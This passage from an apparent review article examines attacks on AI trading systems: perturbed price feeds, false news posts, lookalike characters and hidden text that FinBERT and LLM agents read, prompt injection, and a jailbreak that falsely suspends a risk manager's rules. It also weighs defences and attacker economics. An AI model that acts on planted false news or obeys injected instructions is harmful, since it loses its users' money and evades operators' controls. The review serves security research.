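The first defence Nehemya and colleagues tried was a detector for altered windows. They trained two, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a neural network, on data in which 10% of windows contained the perturbation. The nearest-neighbour detector failed to find the altered windows. The neural network found more of them but raised too many false alarms to be reliable, and both detectors got worse as the weeks passed. The researchers suggest that a detector has to model normal prices, which is close to the forecasting problem that the trading program already handles poorly.

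The second defence was adversarial retraining, which adds altered windows with their correct labels to the training data. When these made up 40% of the data, the share of "rise" forecasts under attack fell from more than 90% to about 70%, and accuracy on unaltered data fell from almost 70% to a little under 60%. Since the baseline for both measures is about 50%, retraining removed roughly half of the attack's effect and half of the model's advantage over guessing. A firm would accept that trade-off only if it expected frequent attacks. Nehemya and colleagues conclude that this kind of retraining doesn't suit trading, which is a fair conclusion for these models, although they tested only one retraining method.

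They also propose buying data from several brokers and discarding prices that don't match, but they didn't test this. They warn that extra feeds cost money, that feeds disagree even without an attack, and that checks slow down a fast trading program. The delay matters little for a program that receives one record a minute. Ordinary disagreements between feeds could hide a single change of 3.6 cents, but a universal perturbation repeats the same pattern. If the defender averaged the differences between two feeds over many windows, the random errors would tend to cancel and the pattern would remain. The detectors failed because they needed a model of normal prices, which comparing feeds doesn't require.

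### Why someone who controls a feed might make only small changes

A broker that wanted to make its customers sell could report a false 5% fall, but a change of hundredths of a percent would be less conspicuous. In *SAMLAF*, a report on their project to test the security of trading systems, Apruzzese and Rizvani (2026) argue that the systems' owners might notice a conspicuous change and move to another broker. Nehemya and colleagues add that some trading programs filter out abnormal prices, that regulators monitor the market, and that small changes could pass for genuine data errors, which are common.

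These are good reasons to keep the change small if an attacker wants to use the same feed for months. They don't apply to someone planning a single large theft, who loses little if the victim notices the next day. They also aren't reasons to compute the change carefully. A saboteur who only wants the victim to trade badly could add random noise, which changed one forecast in six. A dishonest broker has even simpler options, such as sending correct prices a few seconds late. The computed perturbation is useful mainly to an attacker who wants to push forecasts in a chosen direction repeatedly without losing access.

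Some studies allow much larger changes. In *Targeted Manipulation*, an undergraduate research project at the University of Toronto, Luszczynski (2025) attacked N-HiTS, a neural network for forecasting time series. Luszczynski trained it on 360 stocks from the S&P 500 to forecast 20 days of prices from the previous 100. The white-box attacker could change each daily price by up to 2% of the stock's median price, about a hundred times Nehemya and colleagues' average change.

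The attack aims at the slope of the forecast, because a buyer may care more about whether a stock is trending upwards than about its exact predicted price. In the simplest version, the slope is

m = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁),

where y₁ and y₂ are the first and last forecast prices and x₁ and x₂ are their dates. The attacker follows the gradient that makes m larger or smaller. With the 2% limit, the slope doubled from 0.034 to 0.068 dollars a day. A limit of 0.5% increased it by about 30%, and one of 4% by about 165%.

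The average forecast error rose only from $2.15 to $2.26. A standard attack designed to maximise the error raised it to $3.38 but left the slope almost unchanged. A tester who measured only forecast error would therefore judge the standard attack more effective, even though the other attack is better at creating a false trend.

Luszczynski trained a neural network to distinguish attacked price series from genuine ones, and it was right only 52% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its specificity, the share of one of the two classes it identified correctly, was 26% to 28%. These results are weak evidence that the attack would go unnoticed, because anyone can easily look up a well-known stock's past prices, and a 2% discrepancy would be obvious. The attack also optimises 300 days of prices together, so a change to an early price depends on prices the attacker couldn't know until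 months later.

Luszczynski suggests that an attacker could get access to the model's internals by placing malicious software on the victim's computer. The objection to small changes is strongest in that case, because someone who can run code next to the model could replace the forecast itself and would need to alter the data slightly only to leave less evidence.

### One stock on one day

*The Ephemeral Threat* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2025) gives the attacker much less power. The attacker intercepts the data between a broker and a trading system, and can make a small change to the price of one stock on one day that looks like a transmission error. The researchers call this an ephemeral perturbation. The attacker has no access to the system's internals, so they can't work out the best day or size for the change.

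Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) report in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* that their group had reviewed about 7,000 papers from 2013 to 2023 and found only six on attacks on trading systems. Apruzzese and Rizvani criticise such work for unrealistic threat models, unpublished code and a focus on the model's errors instead of the whole system's results. They also found no open-source trading system good enough to attack, so they built one. It uses LSTM networks to predict the next day's prices for 38 stocks, then decides what to buy and sell. Without an attack, it increased its starting capital by 25% over 666 simulated days. The simulation was a replay backtest, which uses recorded prices that do not respond to the system's trades.

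The researchers then repeated the simulation, attacking a different day each time. More than 60% of the perturbations they tested lowered the system's final return. In one example, three perturbations of different sizes barely changed the forecasts, yet the system made a different trade and ended with a smaller profit.

A small change to a data feed can have a lasting effect because a trading system has limited cash. Suppose a forecast is just above the level at which the system buys Ford shares, and a false price pushes the forecast just below it. The system keeps its cash and buys another stock the next day. A week later, it lacks the cash for a third stock it would otherwise have bought. The false price is gone by then, but the system's holdings still differ from what they would have been without it.

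The 60% share of harmful perturbations shows that a trading system can be sensitive to tiny errors, but it doesn't show that an attacker can exploit this reliably. If a perturbation simply reshuffles the later trades, some of the new sequences will earn more than the original and some will earn less. By chance alone, about half might do worse. The share could be higher if the original run was lucky, a possibility given that the researchers set out to build a system that was profitable in this simulation. Apruzzese and Rizvani acknowledge that a perturbation can raise the victim's profit. The average loss, and a comparison with ordinary data errors of the same size, would be better evidence of whether an attacker can reliably cause harm.

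### Choosing when to attack a live stream

An attacker who knows the model might do better by choosing when to alter the data. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who sees only the recent part of a data stream and has to decide at each step whether to alter it. They tested the method on household electricity use, but an attacker on a live price feed would face the same restriction.

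Their white-box attacker calculates a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next value with a given probability. The attacker acts only when this interval is among the widest in recent records, with a target such as the top 10%. With attacks on fewer than 10% of time steps, the forecast error was up to 2.42 times as large as under an existing attack that doesn't select its moments. The selective attacks were also harder to detect in every setting they tested.

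The factor of 2.42 probably overstates the effect of the selection. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues measure the error only at the steps they attacked, and steps with wide intervals are hard to predict even without an attack. They don't report the error at those same steps without an attack, so some of the difference may not come from the attack. They also describe these as moments when the model is confident, although a wide interval normally indicates low confidence.

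The method may not work as well on prices. Nehemya and colleagues' attack was weakest in the most turbulent of their six weeks, when price forecasts would presumably have had wide intervals too. However, one of the two attackers wanted a particular forecast, while the other wanted any large error.

### What a query costs in a market

Someone who controls a data feed can choose the input for a query but may not see the response. A hacker who intercepts only incoming prices doesn't learn how the victim trades on them, but a broker does because it both sends the prices and receives the customer's orders. A dishonest broker could try a perturbation, see whether an order follows, and adjust the next perturbation. Nehemya and colleagues include such a broker among their attackers but don't let it use the information from orders.

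Even the broker sees only part of the model's response to a query. If no order arrives, the forecast may not have changed, or it may have changed but the execution rules blocked a trade because costs were too high or the customer already held enough shares. The broker also can't repeat the query under the same conditions, because the market has changed.

For someone who can only place orders on an exchange, the answer is far less clear. Trades in the public data don't carry the victim's name, so the attacker has to detect the victim's reaction among everyone else's trading. Suppose that sellers start most of the trades in half of all minutes, and that a successful probe would raise this share to 55%. If the attacker compares n minutes with a probe to n minutes without one, the standard error of the difference is about

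√(0.5 / n).

The difference of 0.05 is twice the standard error when n is 800, so the attacker needs about 800 probes to find out with reasonable confidence whether one perturbation works. At a loss of a dollar per probe, slightly more than the average cost of Goldblum and colleagues' attacks before fees, the test costs $800. At one probe a minute, it takes about two trading days.

An attacker could afford one such answer at about $800, but a search that needs 1,000 of them would cost $800,000 and take about eight years. The victim would have replaced the model many times by then. The attacker would also have placed 800,000 sets of orders and cancelled most of them, a pattern that exchanges look for. A larger reaction from the victim would require fewer probes, since doubling the difference it makes cuts the number to a quarter. The attacker's best targets are therefore firms that trade heavily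 in thinly traded stocks.

Attackers can have four main levels of access, and the trading experiments cover them unevenly.

| Access | What the attacker learns from the target | How it could arise in trading | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score queries | A probability or score for each possible output | Access inside the firm | Ataiefard and Hemmati, while training the adversary |
| Accept-or-reject queries | Only the final decision | A broker that sees its customer's orders | Ataiefard and Hemmati, with the victim's actions visible |
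| Substitute model | Nothing | A model trained on public market data | Goldblum and colleagues; Nehemya and colleagues |
| No queries and no substitute | Nothing | A change chosen without any model | Wu and colleagues; Rizvani and colleagues (2025) |

Ataiefard and Hemmati come closest to testing an adversary that can query its victim. Their adversary can see the victim's actions, and its reward during training depends on the output of the victim's policy, so it learns directly whether it has changed the victim's behaviour. It reduced the profits of three victims by 85% to 139%, where a reduction above 100% means a profit became a loss. Because the adversary received clear feedback at no cost, these results don't show what it could learn from anonymous trades. None of the other experiments in the table tested that either.

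Trading models are hard to query through the market, but systems that respond to each user can be easier to query. For example, a person who tries a stolen card learns within seconds whether the payment was approved.

An attacker who can't usefully query a trading firm's model has to rely on a substitute model or on luck. A substitute needs the right inputs more than the right architecture. In both experiments with substitute models, the substitute had the same inputs as the victim model, which an outsider would have to guess. The attacker also has to know which stocks the firm trades. Rizvani and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker could infer one of them from the firm's earlier trades. This would be easy for the firm's broker but much harder for anyone who sees only the public record.

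## False or doctored news against language-model trading agents

An outsider who wants to mislead a trading model through prices has to guess which features of the data it uses. Misleading it through news is easier because many trading programs take in headlines and social media posts as plain text, and anyone with a social media account can write a post that such a program may collect.

### Limits on a change to text

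Researchers can limit an attack on prices in cents or dollars, but there is no similar unit for changes to a sentence. Adding the word "not" takes only a few letters and reverses the meaning, while a complete rewording can keep the meaning the same. Some studies therefore limit the number of posts or words the attacker may add. Others require that the result pass for ordinary news with a reader or a detection program, or allow only changes that a human reader can't see.

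The model's changed answer is also harder to call an error when the attack uses text. A false report that a chief executive has been arrested does not change the company, but anyone who believed it would have good reason to sell. A model that sells in response has interpreted the report correctly but wrongly treated it as true.

In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) say they were the first to study adversarial attacks on financial models that read text. They attacked three neural networks that use prices and tweets to predict whether a share will rise or fall. Because an attacker can't edit other people's tweets, they allowed only one added tweet, a copy of a genuine one with a single word replaced by a near-synonym. The attack was white-box because it used the model's gradient to choose the tweet and the word.

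Adding one tweet changed between 12% and 20% of the models' correct forecasts, compared with between 4.5% and 12% when the tweet and word were chosen at random. The attack improved little when the attacker could use more tweets and words, but a great deal when the attacker could replace the original tweet. In a simulation of about two years, an investor who started with $10,000 lost $3,200 more under attack than without it. The model was a poor guide even without the attack, when the portfolio lost a quarter of its value.

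### Agents with brokerage accounts

Xie and colleagues' models only make forecasts, but a language-model trading agent that reads similar text also decides what to do and places the orders. The US broker Robinhood (2026) announced in September that it was building such agents into its app, where customers instruct them in plain English. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that all of the broker's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, although Robinhood itself described the agents as "coming soon" to eligible US customers.

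More than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for their own agents since May, and eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect agents. Roberts writes that agents on Robinhood were transacting nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood's own figure is for uses of its tools, which presumably include requests for data as well as orders.

A Robinhood agent can spend only the money in a separate account, and the customer has to approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. One of the optional data services tracks stories spreading on social media, so public posts can reach the agent. Roberts adds that it is unclear who would be liable if an agent's trading went wrong.

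### An attacker who can only post

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tests an attacker who can only post text in a public channel. The attacker doesn't know the agent's model or instructions, can't alter its code and has no money to trade with. The experiment assumes that the agent's news feed picks up the post.

Most of the roughly 10,000 decisions in the study came from one simple agent, which makes a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agent follows trends in 15 US stocks, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. It receives prices, technical indicators, its current holdings and some news, and it returns an action (buy, sell or hold) and a number of shares.

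Let m be the market data, x the ordinary news, a the attacker's text and π the agent's decision. An attack succeeds if

π(m, x + a) ≠ π(m, x),

where "+" means adding the text to the news. Any change in the action or the number of shares counts, whether or not it is the change the attacker wanted. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so Wang and Saxena also ran the agent 150 times with no added text. Its decision never changed, which rules out random variation as an explanation.

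The table shows the results for 25 false texts and 20 texts containing instructions, each tried ten times on every stock. The instructions are a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to try to override the operator's orders to the model.

| What the attacker added | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A false report of a specific event | 79.1% |
| An invented set of technical indicators | 64.8% |
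| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A vague claim about market sentiment | 50.7% |
| All false information | 61.7% |
| All injected instructions | 13.8% |

The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap. A quarter of the injected instructions were meant to make the agent misuse software tools, which it doesn't have, and without them the rate is 16.2%. The one-sided evidence came with an instruction to consider nothing else, so it is partly prompt injection. But even the weakest kind of false information changed far more decisions than the strongest kind of instruction, which changed 22.8%. A developer who tests an agent only for obedience to injected instructions would miss most of this weakness.

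The 62% is harder to interpret as a measure of error, because an agent that trades on news should change its decision when important news arrives. An agent that ignored all news would score zero. To tell excessive trust from ordinary responsiveness, a tester would also have to add genuine reports of similar events and count how often the decision changed.

The number of runs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Ten nearly identical repetitions add little information, and all the runs in the table concern the same trading day. Two short false reports changed the decision on all 15 stocks every time. Wang and Saxena account for the repetition by treating each stock as one observation, and they estimate that the true success rate of those reports is between 78% and 100%.

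### Sources, urgency and the agent's own plan

When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the urgent wording from one of those two reports, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the claim stayed the same. Presenting the claim as unconfirmed weakened the attack but didn't stop it. They conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility and not to evidence. The test used one stock for each report and five repetitions, so it shows that such cues can be decisive, but not how often they are.

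The agent checked which company a report was about. When the report named a company other than the one being traded, the agent changed its decision only 7% of the time, mostly when the two were related technology firms. Adding up to 240 other headlines to the feed did not change the effect of a strong false report. However, none of those headlines contradicted the report, and a denial from the company might have more effect than unrelated stories.

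The attacks' success also depended on what the agent planned to do. On the test day, it planned to hold (make no trade) in ten stocks and buy the other five. Invented indicators changed 91% of the hold decisions but only 12% of the buy decisions. An agent planning to hold could treat them as a reason to trade, while one planning to buy had real indicators supporting its plan. False reports of specific events changed 69% of the hold decisions and all of the buy decisions.

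No attack succeeded when the agent already owned the stock, because the false news was bad and the agent was already going to sell. Wang and Saxena rightly don't count this as robustness. In a separate test of 22 invented events, a false report of unexpectedly high profits changed 71% of decisions, and one of unexpectedly low profits changed 22%. The same effect helps explain the difference, since an agent with no shares has nothing to sell.

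The success rate in the test of invented events also depends on the counting rule. The agent changed its decision in 543 of 990 runs, or 55%. Counting only the 474 changes that matched the action the attacker intended lowers the rate to 48% of all runs. Most of the remaining changes still suited the attacker, since bad news made the agent cancel a purchase but not sell. For vague claims about sentiment, only about half of the changes matched the attacker's intention.

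The effect of the attacks also depended heavily on the operator's instructions. In a test on five stocks, the attacks changed 70% of decisions when the agent's instructions were to trade aggressively and 28% when they were to be conservative. The conservative instructions protected only the stocks that the agent had planned to hold.

### Other models and groups of agents

GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family, ignored the invented indicators and the claims of agreement between sources, both of which conflicted with market data it had received. It still changed 93% of its decisions after false reports of specific events, which nothing in its input contradicted. GPT-5, a reasoning model, changed 43% after the same reports. It ignored the false report of an arrest for the two stocks where it had no position, but not for the three where it did. Overall, GPT-4o changed 44% of its decisions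 and GPT-5 changed 45%, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. These figures cover only five texts on five stocks.

In most of the experiments, the false text carried a label marking it as adversarial. When Wang and Saxena removed the label and placed the text among ordinary headlines, GPT-4o-mini changed 60% of its decisions, up from 34%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 46%, up from none. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed about 70% either way. A tester who used only labelled text would have judged Claude immune. The comparison used the 12 attacks that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so the rates would probably be lower for a random selection.

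All six models are older than the strongest models available in December 2026, so the results don't show how those would respond. Robinhood's customers can choose newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.8. Wang and Saxena defend their focus on small, cheap models by arguing that news loses its value within seconds or minutes, too quickly for slower reasoning. That argument doesn't apply to their simulation, where the agent decides once a day and its orders fill at the next market opening.

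Wang and Saxena compared a single trading agent with three ways of dividing the work among several agents. They used eight stocks and one text of each kind.

| Arrangement | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A single agent | 75% |
| A news analyst, then a risk reviewer, then a trader | 28% |
| Three analysts reporting to an aggregator, then a trader | 9% |
| Three analysts who debate, then a trader | 74% |

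The false story appeared in the analysts' or reviewer's output in every run. With an aggregator, the trader received a cautious summary and usually didn't act on it. When the analysts debated, they turned the same story into an apparent consensus.

The 9% may come from a general reluctance to act on news. Without an attack, the system with an aggregator traded only one stock in eight, the same as the single agent, so it wasn't simply inactive. But an operator would need to know whether it would have acted on a genuine report of an arrest before calling the arrangement a defence. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, another 2026 study that Wang and Saxena discuss, concluded that no arrangement is inherently robust.

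### What the false news did to the account

Wang and Saxena measured the financial effect by running the single agent over two months of recorded prices for six stocks. Each account had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. One false report had little effect. Compared with no attack, the average account ended with $30 more after false good news and $125 more after false bad news.

They then repeated the false news throughout the two months. The table shows the difference from an account without the attack. Drawdown is the largest fall from an account's peak value, in percentage points.

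| Stock | Good news: final value | Good news: drawdown | Bad news: final value | Bad news: drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +15.4 | +$45 | −1.5 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | +16.7 | $0 | 0.0 |
| Google | +$668 | +6.5 | −$783 | −4.5 |
| Meta | +$823 | +3.4 | +$353 | −5.6 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | +4.6 | −$799 | −8.1 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | +0.7 | −$670 | −4.7 |
| Average | +$1,309 | +7.9 | −$309 | −4.1 |

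The sustained campaign of false good news left the average victim $1,309 better off, because it made the agent buy during a period when most of these stocks rose. Excluding Micron, the average gain was $590. Each false report led the agent to buy $16,000 to $17,000 of shares, most of the $20,000 available, and the drawdowns grew deeper. In a falling market, the same purchases would have produced losses. The attack still did harm by exposing the account to far more risk than its owner's strategy called for, which a tester who looked only at the final balance would have missed.

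These accounts traded in a backtest that replayed historical prices, so even purchases that used most of an account's money didn't move the price. The result would also differ if many agents read the same post and traded at once.

### Attackers with more access

Rizvani and colleagues (2026) studied doctored headlines that look normal to a human reader. They assume an attacker who can alter the headlines about one stock on one day, either by writing or editing them or by breaking into the chain between the publisher and the trading system. In one attack, lookalike characters in a company's name stop the model from linking the headline to the company. In the other, the attacker adds text that the web page doesn't display but the model still reads, which makes the headline seem negative to the model.

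Rizvani and colleagues tested a trading system that combined an LSTM's price forecasts with the output of FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text that rates headlines as good or bad news. The system started with $1 million and earned 19.2% over 14 months of trading ten large US stocks. They then repeated the simulation with manipulated headlines for each stock and day with news. Lookalike characters kept FinBERT from identifying the company in 99% of headlines and lowered the final return by an average of 3.67 percentage points. Hidden text reversed the rating of 66% of headlines and lowered the return by an average of 3.18 points. In the worst case, manipulating a single day's headlines lowered the return by 17.7 points, almost the whole profit.

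The lookalike attack occasionally raised the return. The average absolute change was 4.46 points, which means losses outweighed gains by about ten to one. This is stronger evidence of reliable harm than the group's earlier result for false prices. It also suggests that the system is fragile, since losing one stock's headlines for one day removed about a fifth of the profit. A fault in the news feed that dropped the same headlines would presumably cost as much, so the operator would have a reason to fix the weakness even without an attacker.

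Replacing FinBERT with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, reduced the average change in return caused by lookalike characters to 0.5 percentage points. Without an attack, however, the system earned 16.8% with o3 and 19.5% with FinLLaMA, the most profitable model. FinLLaMA's return changed by 3.9 points under attack. If all those changes were losses, an operator who expects at most one such attack in 14 months would earn more on average with o3 only if the chance of that attack is above about 80%.

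Rizvani and colleagues also surveyed 27 people who work in financial technology, and 24 thought it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could mislead a language model into a wrong trade. The question was about manipulated news in general, so the answers don't show that an attacker could get hidden text into a professional news feed.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, turned plausibility into a formal limit. For a genuine news item n and an altered version n′, they require

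similarity(n′, n) ≥ τₛ and detectability(n′) ≤ τ_d,

where τₛ and τ_d are fixed thresholds. Automated evaluators supply both scores, so the limit measures what looks plausible to a program, which may differ from what looks plausible to a person. The attacker also learns which earlier changes affected the victim's decisions and can write to part of the agent's instructions. Someone who can only post has neither power.

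Liu and colleagues added false news items every day for 60 days of Bitcoin trading in 2023. These items made up 69% of the news the agent retrieved, and the agent's decision changed on 16 of the 60 days (26.67%). When the agent also received a summary of past price movements, its decision changed on 11 days (18.33%). A difference of five days is weak evidence that price history protects an agent.

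The attack barely affected the agent's profit, which fell from 23.5% to 22.27%. Three rival attacks changed fewer decisions, yet the agent earned between 40% and 53% under them, far more than without an attack. Counting changed decisions therefore doesn't reliably measure financial harm. This attack's success rate was also much lower than Wang and Saxena's, even though the attacker had more access. The markets and agents differed, but the strict plausibility limit may be part of the reason, since a slightly altered story gives an agent less reason to trade than an invented arrest.

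*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies the attacker with the most access, one who operates inside the trading system and can replace its news, rewrite its instructions or falsify its record of holdings. Yan and colleagues gave each agent $5,000 to trade about 100 US stocks over one month of recorded prices, without fees.

An agent that chose its own tools and actions earned 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with false news. Yan and colleagues report that false news had little effect on a second agent, which followed fixed steps and earned 5.83% with false news. That conclusion is doubtful, because the same type of agent earned only 0.91% to 0.99% in the clean runs they report for other tests. If those runs are comparable, false news raised the second agent's return a great deal.

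Falsifying the second agent's record of its holdings did far more damage. The record still listed shares that the agent had already sold, so it kept selling and lost 61%. Rewriting the first agent's instructions cut its return from 7.81% to 0.89%. Wang and Saxena's injected instructions rarely worked because they arrived as part of the news, whereas this attacker could change the agent's own instructions.

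| Study | Access assumed | Changes allowed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Posting, with full knowledge of the model | One added tweet with one word changed | 12% to 20% of correct forecasts changed |
| Wang and Saxena | Posting only | A visible false text | 62% of decisions changed |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Control of headlines before they reach the system | Invisible edits, for one stock on one day | Return 3 to 4 points lower on average |
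| Liu and colleagues | Feedback from the agent and access to part of its instructions | Altered news that passes two plausibility tests | 27% of decisions changed |
| Yan and colleagues | Inside the trading system | False news, instructions or records | One agent's return down from 11.59% to 5.26% with false news; another lost 61% with false records |

### Filters and provenance checks

A filter that checks only the text of a news item can block some of these attacks. Rizvani and colleagues wrote one that converts lookalike characters back to ordinary ones. It stopped their version of the lookalike attack and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. Other lookalikes and ways of hiding text would need more rules. Filters can also search for phrases that give a model instructions.

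None of this helps against a well-written false report. Suppose that a filter D labels each text "block" or "pass", and that false and genuine reports of sudden events have the same wording, length and style. Then

P(D blocks a false report) = P(D blocks a genuine report).

A filter that blocks 95% of the false reports would also block 95% of the genuine ones, because the two differ only in whether the event happened, and the filter can't determine that from the text. Wang and Saxena's test of wording supports this argument, since the named source and urgent tone that made the false report effective are also normal in breaking news. The argument is weaker for careless fabrications, which may contain errors or other traces that a filter can learn to detect.

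Provenance checks help an agent judge a report by its source. The agent might act only on an announcement that matches a company's official filing, or give less weight to an unknown account than to an established news agency. But a report from a known source can still be false. In 2013, attackers posted a false story about an explosion at the White House from the Associated Press's own Twitter account, so the story would have passed a check of the account. A strict rule would also make the agent ignore genuine news that first appears in an unofficial source.

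Agreement between sources is useful only if they are independent. Ten websites that copy one post provide no more evidence than the post itself, and an attacker can post the same story from several accounts. The price may also move while an agent waits for an independent report. In an earlier survey of 15 academic trading systems, Wang and Saxena found none that both verified where a news item came from and checked it against other outlets.

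An operator who can't verify a report quickly can still limit what the agent does with it. If the agent could spend at most 5% of the $20,000 available in Wang and Saxena's simulation on the basis of unverified news, a false report would lead to a purchase of at most $1,000 instead of about $16,000. The agent would also earn less from genuine news that it couldn't yet confirm. Wang and Saxena propose this kind of limit but didn't measure its effect. They recommend comparing defences by how many attacks still succeed when each defence blocks the same share of genuine news, so that a defence can't score well by blocking all news.

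Robinhood's approval setting lets a customer check a story before the agent trades on it. The customer could look for a company statement or a second news report, but would need time to do this for every trade. If the article contained hidden text like that tested by Rizvani and colleagues, a customer who opened it would see an ordinary headline. For the customer to catch the hidden text, the app would have to show exactly what the model received.

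## The attacker's profit, as distinct from the victim's errors

A false report that gets past the filters and the customer can make an agent trade, but that trade alone pays the attacker nothing. To profit, the attacker needs a position whose value depends on what the victim does. Most of the model attacks described so far gave the attacker no such position, so their results show how well the attacks work but not whether anyone would have a financial reason to carry them out.

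### Four quantities

Suppose a trading agent owns 1,000 Ford shares and plans to keep them. An attacker has sold short 5,000 Ford shares at $9.00, borrowing the shares to sell in the hope of buying them back for less. The attacker posts a false story about a recall, the agent sells, and its sale lowers the price by a cent.

| Quantity | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | The forecast and what the price does | The agent expects a fall of 20 cents; the price falls by one |
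| Changed decision | The agent's action with and without the attack | It sells instead of holding |
| Victim's loss | The victim's account with and without the attack | $40, if it sells at $8.99 and buys back at $9.03 |
| Attacker's gain | The attacker's account with and without the attack | $50 before costs, from buying back 5,000 shares a cent cheaper |

Studies often report one measure of an attack's effect as if it stood for the others. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) explains why forecast error is a poor guide to a trader's loss. Common error measures treat overestimates and underestimates alike, while the loss depends on the decision that follows and on the cost of trading. A changed decision can even help the victim. If an attack makes a trading agent sell its Ford shares, and the price drops to $8.80 the next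 day for an unrelated reason, the agent can buy them back for $190 less than it received.

The attacker's gain can also differ from the victims' losses because other traders may gain or lose from the attack too. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) simulated a market with ten fast traders who predict prices from the order book and a thousand others who don't look at it. When a spoofer joined, it made a profit and the ten fast traders lost money. The other thousand did better than before, presumably because the fast traders could no longer exploit them. A tester who looked only at the average result for everyone except the spoofer could have missed the harm to the fast traders.

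The spoofer's strategy was also profitable without spoofing, so only the profit above that level counts as a gain from the attack. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also report the attacker's profit and the harm separately. In their simulations, both were much smaller in liquid markets, where large orders are easy to fill.

### What an attacker can expect to earn

The attacker's expected profit from one attempt is

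expected profit = Vm − T − D − pF,

where V is the value of the attacker's position, m is the percentage by which the attack moves the price in the attacker's favour, T is the cost of trading, D is the expected loss on decoy orders, p is the probability of a penalty and F is its size. Fabre and Challet subtract the same decoy loss, and Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) include an expected fine. An attack through news needs no decoys, so D is zero.

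Suppose an attacker holds a $500,000 position and moves the price by 0.2%, gaining $1,000. Trading costs of $500 and decoy losses of $100 reduce the profit to $400. If the attacker also faces a 0.1% chance of a $1 million penalty, the expected cost of the penalty is $1,000 and the attack has an expected loss of $600.

| Input | Assumed value | Value at which the attacker breaks even |
|---|---|---|
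| Position | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| Induced move | 0.2% | 0.32% |
| Trading costs | $500 | None; free trading still leaves a $100 loss |
| Decoy losses | $100 | None; without them the loss is $500 |
| Chance of a penalty | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Size of the penalty | $1 million | $400,000 |

Each row changes one input and keeps the others fixed. This makes the larger position look more profitable than it would be, because trading costs normally grow with the position. If these costs stayed at 0.1% of the position, the attacker would need $1.1 million to break even.

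Whether the attacker profits on average depends here on the chance of a penalty. Two people who agree on every other figure would reach opposite conclusions if one thought that authorities punish one attempt in 1,000 and the other thought one in 5,000, and they could not settle the disagreement with a laboratory experiment. The attacker's wealth also matters. If the chance is one in 1,000, someone with only $200,000 to lose faces an expected fine of $200, not $1,000, and comes out $200 ahead on average, if they disregard the risk of prison.

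The induced move is also hard to estimate. Wang and Saxena suggest that someone who traded ahead of their deceived agents might earn about $10 per agent. An attacker would need about 100 such agents, all reacting to the same post, to make the $1,000 in the example. This is a rough calculation, and trading ahead requires capital and a brokerage account, which their attacker doesn't have. They nevertheless count every changed decision as a success because, they say, any change "already extracts value". That is too strong, since a changed decision benefits only someone who took a suitable position beforehand, and only if the victim's trade is large enough to affect that position.

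### When trading costs exceed the gain

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) separately measures what a spoofing-like strategy gains from moving the price and whether it makes money. It runs each strategy twice in a simulated order book, once with prices that respond to displayed orders and once with prices that don't. The difference between the two results is the gain from the price response. A search program looks for strategies that increase this gain without setting off the simulator's alerts.

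The first search found a strategy that gained 2.84 tick-lots per session with a price response estimated from one day of Microsoft trading. A tick-lot is the smallest price step multiplied by one unit of trading. With a stronger, assumed response, the gain was 9.78. But measured by total wealth, the strategies found lost between 15.7 and 24.5 tick-lots per session.

The spread between buying and selling prices explains the loss. The strategies gained roughly 0.1 to 0.4 ticks per lot, while trading immediately cost about one tick, so someone who trades only to exploit the manipulation loses money. Someone who has to buy those lots anyway pays the spread with or without the attack, so for them the gain is a saving.

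The result also depends on how the simulated price responds. Nandi and colleagues tried a cruder rule in which quotes jump by two ticks once buy or sell orders dominate the book by a set amount. A scripted strategy then made 22 tick-lots per session. When a cap on the account's total displayed orders kept the book below that threshold, the same strategy lost 26. In a separate simulator, where prices move only because other simulated traders react, displaying six times as many orders had no more effect after one second. If real markets behave like that, an attacker can't move the price further just by using larger decoys.

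These experiments provide little evidence about how likely the attacker is to be penalized. A detector trained on similar strategies flagged all 2,400 test sessions of the strategies the search had found, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of an honest market maker. An investigator would have to tell the attacker's sessions from the honest ones before anyone was fined.

### Poisoning Agentic Alpha

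*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far changed decisions and losses can diverge. The study tested a team of language-model agents that reads prices, news and Reddit posts and decides each day whether to buy, sell or hold. The test covered 305 decisions, one per day for each of Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Bitcoin over 61 trading days in early 2026. The models' training data ended before then, so they couldn't have memorised the prices.

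The system is a team of agents with four roles: analysts summarise the data, researchers argue for and against buying, a trader proposes an action, and a risk manager makes the final decision. One attacker can only plant content on websites that the system reads, while the other can tamper with an agent's instructions or input.

The first attacker replaces one in ten news articles with an invented story, or adds hidden instructions to one in ten social media posts. The second can order a researcher to argue for one side regardless of the data, give the trader the goal of doing the opposite of what the analysis supports, or send the risk manager a false notice that suspends the risk rules. The false notice is a jailbreak, a text meant to make a model ignore its restrictions.

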